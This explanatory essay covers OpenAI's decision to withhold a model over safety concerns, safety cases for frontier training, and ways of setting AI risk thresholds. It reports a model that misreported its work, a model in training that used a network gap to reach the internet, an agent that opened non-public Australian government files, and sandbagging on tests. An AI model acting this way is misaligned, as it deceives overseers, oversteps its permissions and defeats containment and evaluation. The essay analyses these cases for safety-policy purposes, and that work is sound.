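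OpenAI plausibly had reasons besides safety for withholding the model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so withholding it was partly ordinary quality control. OpenAI also hoped to use the same base model for further training, so it gave up a release without abandoning the base model. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the company didn't say whether it would continue testing the model internally.

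### Safety cases and the unfinished revision

OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the rewrite as already under way. OpenAI had expected to make the update before a model reached Critical, but it had apparently not published a new version by early December, three months after its first model did. Its new rules for monitoring and containment are scattered across blog posts, so it is hard to tell which ones it regards as commitments.

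On 29 September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for the reinforcement learning of frontier models. A company would have to argue from evidence that a training run is safe to carry out, much as a carmaker does for a driverless vehicle. OpenAI's guidelines have three parts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- training the model not to exploit flaws in its tasks, partly by removing tasks that reward cheating
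- containing it in secure environments that other models have tried to break out of
- monitoring it with a system that can pause a run automatically, and keeping records that nobody can alter.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first assesses what a model can do, but the model may do harm during training before that assessment is finished. A safety case would fill this gap by requiring the company to consider how the training run itself could go wrong.

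Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that a model tries to escape during a run, a 1-in-50 chance that an attempt gets past the containment and a 1-in-20 chance that the monitors miss it. If these are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 in 10,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at hiding its intentions. If the monitors would miss half of such escapes, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. A good safety case would have to address this dependence, and somebody would still have to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is acceptable.

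OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The proposal covered only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release. The document also says frontier training should take place without live internet access.

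The November post followed another containment failure. On 20 September, a model in training had used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, so the decision to shut a model down is now likely to take longer than the shutdown itself.

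### What OpenAI's restraint can show

The Astra case is good evidence that a company will sometimes follow its own policy even when this puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI delayed training, used computing power for monitoring and limited a product that some customers wanted. It would probably have acted differently if it cared only about its market share. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi thought this left Anthropic in a strong position with its newest model.

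It is much weaker evidence that the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the published tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Its leaders make the final decisions on releases and on amendments to the framework. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in some cases if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's judgement about Astra may still have been right, but a company that wanted to release an unsafe model could have followed the same steps and made the same statements.

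Outsiders also learn mainly about the restraint a company chooses to announce. The announcement can itself help the company, because calling a model the first to reach Critical advertises its abilities to security firms and governments.

Independent testing could answer some of these doubts. The framework provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. On 7 August, the company said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra. In its 1 September post, it mentioned outside red-teamers, who try to break a model's safeguards, but didn't name them or report their results separately. It left further details to the system card. An outside body could test a model's hacking ability and honesty before release, and OpenAI's assessment would be more convincing if one had published its own conclusion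 about whether Astra had reached Critical and whether the safeguards worked.

A shared standard would help such a body decide what to look for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi. But if the companies control it, they will still choose the level of risk for everyone else.

### Australia's proposed standards

ITPro reports that OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian health care statistics site. An agent gained access to non-public government files, and OpenAI was late to disclose the breach.

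The incident fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the levels in its framework were little help in deciding how to respond. California's narrow incident rules probably didn't cover it either. Any report under those rules would have gone to California officials, not to the government whose files the agent had opened.

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced a plan for mandatory frontier AI standards, but it has not yet defined their thresholds. It will have to decide which models the standards cover, how much risk a developer may accept and which incidents a developer must report. The incident bears most directly on the reporting decision. If Australia copied California's reporting threshold, a developer whose agent read confidential government files might still have no duty to report it. A rule that developers must report any unauthorised access to a government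 system within a few days would have covered this case, and nobody would have had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

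## Methods for setting a threshold where no government has set one

Australia has not yet defined its thresholds, and few governments have published any limit on catastrophic risk from AI. In the meantime, a developer has to decide for itself which test results should stop a release. Researchers have proposed three methods:

- Koessler and colleagues work out the test score from a written limit on risk.
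- Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, match each level of ability with a required level of safeguards.
- Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, set the threshold deliberately low, because they doubt that anyone can estimate the risk well.

### An illustrative limit

In an example with made-up figures, a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills about ten people. Its experts think that small groups make 20 attempts a year.

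If the model raises each attempt's chance of success by a small amount d, it raises the yearly chance of at least one success by about 20 × d. To stay within the limit, d can be at most 0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000.

Nobody can measure a change that small by watching real attacks, so the developer needs something it can measure before release, such as a score on a set of biology tasks. It also needs a reason to think that a given score corresponds to 5 in 100,000.

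### Working from a risk threshold to a test score

Koessler and colleagues recommend three steps. The developer first writes down its risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps that lead from an AI model's abilities to harm. Finally, it uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer relies mainly on it when deciding whether to go ahead. US nuclear regulators similarly consult their safety goals when deciding whether power plants need new general requirements.

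Suppose the developer's risk model divides the biological attack into five stages, and that a group without AI has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000, and the limit allows it to rise to 6 in 100,000. The AI model helps with two of the stages, which depend on written knowledge. The other three depend on materials and equipment, so the model makes no difference to them. Experts estimate how much help a model would give at each score on a test of laboratory problem-solving:

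| Score on the test | Chance of completing each of the two stages | Chance that an attempt succeeds (per 100,000) | Added yearly risk (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 10% | 1.0 | – |
| 50% | 18% | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 24% | 5.8 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 30% | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 40% | 16.0 | 3.0 |

A model that scores 70% is just within the limit of 1 in 1,000. To leave a safety margin, the developer might set its capability threshold at 50%. At that score, the added risk would stay within the limit even if there were 40 attempts a year instead of 20.

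The margin doesn't cover every error. If the model itself caused the 20 extra attempts, it would add 1.1 in 1,000, slightly over the limit, because its contribution would also include attempts that succeed without its help but would not otherwise have been made.

One advantage of this method is that a developer can apply the same limit, in deaths or dollars, to both hacking and biology. It also leaves the developer free to find better or cheaper safeguards, since the limit doesn't specify any.

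The weakness of this method is that the risk threshold doesn't have to constrain the final decision much. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are unreliable. A company that exceeds the threshold might only have to notify its board or run more tests. It could also keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too high, if it sees large benefits in the capability or has good reasons to distrust the estimates.

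This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives a company with a finished product two excuses. In the example, a developer whose model scored 80% could release it without safeguards by arguing that 1.6 in 1,000 is only a rough guess. The developer could make this harder by deciding beforehand who may approve an exception and promising to publish the reason.

### Matching abilities with safeguards

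Campos and colleagues want to tie the limit more closely to the decision. They also have the developer start by setting a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a set period. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe the harm in words and give a number only for the probability. Their example is a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. The example is useful mainly for showing how to express a limit, since a company that adopted the 10% figure would be accepting such damage about once a decade.

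The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually through a test score, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Each pair forms an if-then rule. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain level 3 security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

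In the biological example, suppose the developer aims to keep the added risk at or below 0.5 in 1,000, half its limit. The table shows what share of attackers its safeguards must prevent from getting any useful help:

| Score reached | Added yearly risk without safeguards (per 1,000) | Attackers the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | None |
| 70% | 0.95 | 48% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 69% |
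| 90% | 3.0 | 84% |

A developer that fixes any two of the tolerance, the level of ability and the strength of the safeguards can work out the third. If its best safeguards stop only 60% of attackers, the unprotected model can add no more than 1.25 in 1,000, which corresponds to a score between 70% and 80%. Campos and colleagues think developers will often face this limit, because few safeguards work against the most serious risks. A developer that can't reach the required level of protection must pause development, which is a stronger commitment than delaying a release.

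The safeguards have to make harm less likely or less severe. Ziosi and colleagues exclude measures that only transfer a risk to somebody else, so buying insurance against the attack would not count.

Developers can do most of this work before the final training run. They can forecast a model's abilities from the resources they plan to use in training, which gives them time to build safeguards. They are also under less commercial pressure to find the risk acceptable before they have a product to sell. After release, they should keep monitoring conditions outside the company. If the number of attempts doubled to 40 a year, the developer in the example would have to recalculate every row of the table.

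Campos and colleagues also separate the people who take risks from those who check them. A senior manager owns each risk, while a chief risk officer advises and challenges the managers but owns no risks. Auditors who report to the board, or come from outside the company, check whether the process works.

The main weakness is that the pairs look more exact than they are. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps the risk below the tolerance. Suppose the model scores 90% and the developer believes its safeguards stop 84% of attackers. If they actually stop only 60%, the added risk is 1.2 in 1,000, which exceeds the tolerance even though every indicator looks acceptable.

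Another concern is how a company divides its risk tolerance between different dangers. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget, and would let a developer that wants to focus on coding allocate more of it to the risk of cyberattacks. They want experts to guide this choice, but they count the company's strategic priorities as a legitimate consideration. The public could therefore face more risk from hacking because coding products are profitable.

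### Setting the threshold low on purpose

Raman and colleagues accept that good data will be scarce and call for "good, not perfect" thresholds. Their proposal covers a wider range of harms than the other two, including discrimination and mass unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

For biological and similar weapons, they recommend uplift studies. One group of volunteers plans a fictitious attack using the internet, and another uses the internet and the AI model. Experts then rate the plans. Raman and colleagues would treat the risk as intolerable if, at any stage of an attack, the model did any of the following:

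- raised the chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raised the accuracy or completeness of the plan by at least 25 percentage points
- brought a novice halfway to an expert's level, if that was a gain of at least 10 points.

They call these increases "substantial" and deliberately set them below the "severe" level, at which a novice could match an expert. A smaller increase should prompt more testing but not automatically stop the model, so that developers aren't penalised for measuring carefully.

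Raman and colleagues also advise comparing the threshold with the upper end of the estimate, not just the average. Suppose the developer's threshold is 50% and its model scores 45% on a test of 200 questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 52%, so the true score might be over the threshold and the developer should test further. If the model still scores 45% on 800 questions, the interval narrows to between 42% and 48%, and the developer can be more confident that the model is below the threshold.

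For some intolerable risks, Raman and colleagues would disregard safeguards when judging a model, because attackers can get around them through jailbreaks or remove them through further training. Under this rule, the developer could not release the model that scored 90%, whereas the method of Campos and colleagues would allow it if the safeguards stopped enough attackers. The case for the stricter rule is strongest when a company publishes its model's weights, since it can't monitor or withdraw the copies afterwards.

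The method can also produce thresholds for harms that a yearly probability of disaster doesn't capture well. To detect discrimination, Raman and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes for different groups. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. A system that approved loans for 60% of one group and 45% of another would have a ratio of 0.75. They warn that the ratio can mislead unless the developer also checks for combined effects, such as those on older women from a minority.

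The weakness of the 25-point threshold is that it doesn't correspond to any particular level of risk. A model that raised a whole attempt's chance of success by 25 percentage points would stay within the example's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year only if attempts happened no more than once every 250 years on average.

The result changes again if the developer applies the 25-point threshold to each stage. In the five-stage example, raising one stage from 10% to 35% adds only 2.5 in 100,000 to the chance that an attempt succeeds, half the increase the limit allows. But a model that raised all five stages to 34% would stay under the threshold at each stage while adding about 450 in 100,000, roughly 90 times the allowed increase. Raman and colleagues say that thresholds should ideally come with an explicit risk tolerance and an estimate of likelihood, which would help a developer notice this problem.

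### Choosing the limit itself

None of these methods provides a basis for choosing the limit of 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries use three approaches, including the one some take of looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. Most regulators copy limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year.

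A few regulators use cost-benefit analysis to set a threshold. Maritime regulators took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, measuring benefits by airline revenue, and applied it to shipping. This would be difficult for AI because many of its possible benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries, may never appear in a company's revenue.

Some regulators are disproportionately strict about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills ten people is 1 in 100,000 a year. For 100 deaths it is 1 in 10 million, so an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times less likely. By this standard, the example's limit of 1 in 1,000 for an attack that kills ten people is 100 times too high.

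Campos and colleagues would require the developer to justify such a departure in writing, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. The developer might argue that the model's medical uses would save far more lives than the attack would take. Outsiders who disagreed would at least know the developer's reasons. Campos and colleagues also want developers to consult the public and to seek guidance from regulators where it is available.

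None of the 12 developers in the 2025 SaferAI study had put a figure on its risk tolerance. The study's 65 criteria also covered whether a company sought regulators' guidance and justified its departures from other industries' norms. A company can hardly do either well without a figure, because a regulator can't tell it whether an unstated limit is too high. The Campos paper proposed these practices, and most of its authors worked at SaferAI, so SaferAI isn't a neutral judge of them.

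### Dividing a limit between many models

The developer in the example has chosen a limit for one model, but the public faces the combined risk from all developers' models. If 50 developers each added 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, the total increase would be about 1 in 20.

Suppose there are 50 AI models and society will accept a total added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from them. Each model's equal share is then 2 in a million a year. The example's limit of 1 in 1,000 is 500 times that share and ten times the limit for all 50 models combined.

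Testing whether a model stays within a share that small is almost impossible. With 20 attempts a year, the model could raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 10 million. In the five-stage example, the success rate at each of the two stages it helps with could rise only from 10% to about 10.05%. An uplift study would need more than 5 million volunteers in each group to detect that reliably. If the developer relied on safeguards instead, the safeguards on the model that scored 90% would have to stop all but 1 in 1,500 attackers.

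Equal shares are also easy to manipulate, because a company could release five versions of one model and claim five shares. Every new model would reduce the share of each model already on the market, and a small start-up's model would get the same allowance as one with hundreds of millions of users.

Dividing the limit may also be the wrong approach for misuse. If an attacker uses only one model, the total risk depends on which model attackers choose, not on how many exist. To keep the total within 1 in 10,000 with 20 attempts a year, no model could add more than 5 in a million to an attempt's chance of success. One careless developer could then push the total over the limit, because attackers would choose its model. Dividing the limit makes more sense for loss of control, where each model is a separate danger.

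A developer can't solve this problem alone, since it has no authority over the other 49. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. Until they do, a developer could publish the number of models it assumed when it chose its limit, and the total risk if every developer used the same limit. A company that had to publish a total risk of 1 in 20 a year would probably reconsider its limit.

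### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about many of these choices. The researchers came from GovAI, Oxford and the OECD. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation, from late July to 1 October, drew 45 participants.

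| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions on deployment | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
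| Companies should not use risk thresholds as a strict rule | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts rejected the idea of companies setting thresholds alone, even temporarily, until governments take over (−1.03). This is a problem for all three methods, because a developer with no government limit to follow may have to set one alone. The developer could come closer to what the experts wanted by asking a panel of outsiders to choose the limit. The experts favoured input from universities, civil society groups and the people most affected.

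The experts were less sure how to choose the threshold. They mildly supported basing it on expert opinion, other industries' limits or cost-benefit analysis, with each method scoring around 0.6. They were neutral about basing it on the risks people accept in everyday life.

Participants disagreed most about compute thresholds, and were also divided on whether capability thresholds should determine when a company pauses development. Those from the private sector were slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70). If that split reflects wider opinion, the companies that would have to apply Koessler and colleagues' method may be the least interested in it.

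The results fit that method fairly well, since the experts wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions but were neutral about a strict rule. However, this support is weaker than it seems because Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers and the survey team sought feedback on the statements from researchers who had written about thresholds. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, and that the survey may have implied that they are. Only 116 people completed the survey, nearly a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States, and participants may have interpreted key terms differently.

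### Can anyone estimate these risks?

The most common objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Frontier AI has caused few disasters to learn from, and researchers don't fully understand how the models work or why they fail. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit this uncertainty to produce the estimate it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

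Even risks older than those from AI are hard to estimate. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that estimated a laboratory accident could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The upper figure is 23 times the lower, and critics still contested the assumptions behind the range.

The biological example has the same problem. Suppose there could be anywhere from 5 to 80 attempts a year, and the experts' estimate of how much a model scoring 50% helps each attempt could be three times too high or too low. The model's added risk is then somewhere between 0.04 and 5.4 in 1,000, and that range is too wide to show whether the model is within the limit of 1 in 1,000.

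A developer can respond by basing the decision on the range instead of a single figure. If the whole range is below the limit, the developer can go ahead. If the upper end is above the limit, the developer should gather more evidence or add safeguards. Here, safeguards that stopped 82% of attackers would bring even the upper end down to the limit. However, a developer using this method may spend heavily on protecting a model that was never very dangerous.

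Developers can also reduce risk without knowing exactly how large it is. A filter that stops half of all attackers halves the added risk, whether there are 5 attempts a year or 80. The British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable uses this approach. The experts in the survey supported such a rule for risks that fall between acceptable and unacceptable levels (0.90). The rule still requires a rough estimate of the risk, because nobody can judge whether a $50 million safeguard costs too much without some idea of the harm it prevents.

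Outside review can make it harder to manipulate the estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that none estimates the total risk. An assessor who sees only one of the five stages can't easily adjust the answer to get a model approved. Regulators can also require a company to use outside assessors, or make their own estimates.

Developers can then check the estimates against what happens after release. If the risk model predicted that 20 groups a year would seek help with an attack, but the developer's records showed 100 in six months, the developer would know that its estimate was far too low.

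The uncertainty is a good reason not to base a release decision on one number, but it doesn't justify having no limit. If a developer can't tell whether the added risk is 1 in 25,000 or 1 in 200, that is important information about its model, and a written limit requires the developer to respond to it.

### When capability thresholds assume too much

The opposite objection is that developers who avoid probabilities are already too confident. A capability threshold works only if the test reveals what the model can do and the safeguards hold, so it involves guesswork too, although it seems to require less than a risk estimate. A company that calls its safeguards "sufficient" is making an unstated judgement about probability. The survey's experts doubted both assumptions, agreeing that the limitations of current tests make it hard to set capability thresholds (1.21) and that it is unclear which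 safeguards would be adequate for a given level of ability (1.13).

A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Raman and colleagues propose checking for an earlier warning sign, the model's ability to tell a test from real use. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. If a model is right at least 60% of the time, they would stop scaling it up and treat its other test results with suspicion, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They have little confidence in this figure, partly because a model could hide this ability by answering at random.

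Campos and colleagues expect ability tests to become insufficient eventually, however carefully developers run them, because once a model is clearly able to cause serious harm, a developer needs positive evidence that it won't. In early 2025, they knew of no method that could provide strong evidence of this for large language models, so they want developers to have a credible plan for creating one.

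In the meantime, a developer can include its doubts in the risk estimate. Suppose the model in the example scored 45%, which corresponds to an added risk of about 0.4 in 1,000, but the developer's staff think there is a 1-in-5 chance that it was sandbagging and could have scored 80%, which corresponds to 1.6 in 1,000. The expected added risk is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64 in 1,000. That is above the developer's target of 0.5 in 1,000, so the model would need safeguards even though it passed the test.
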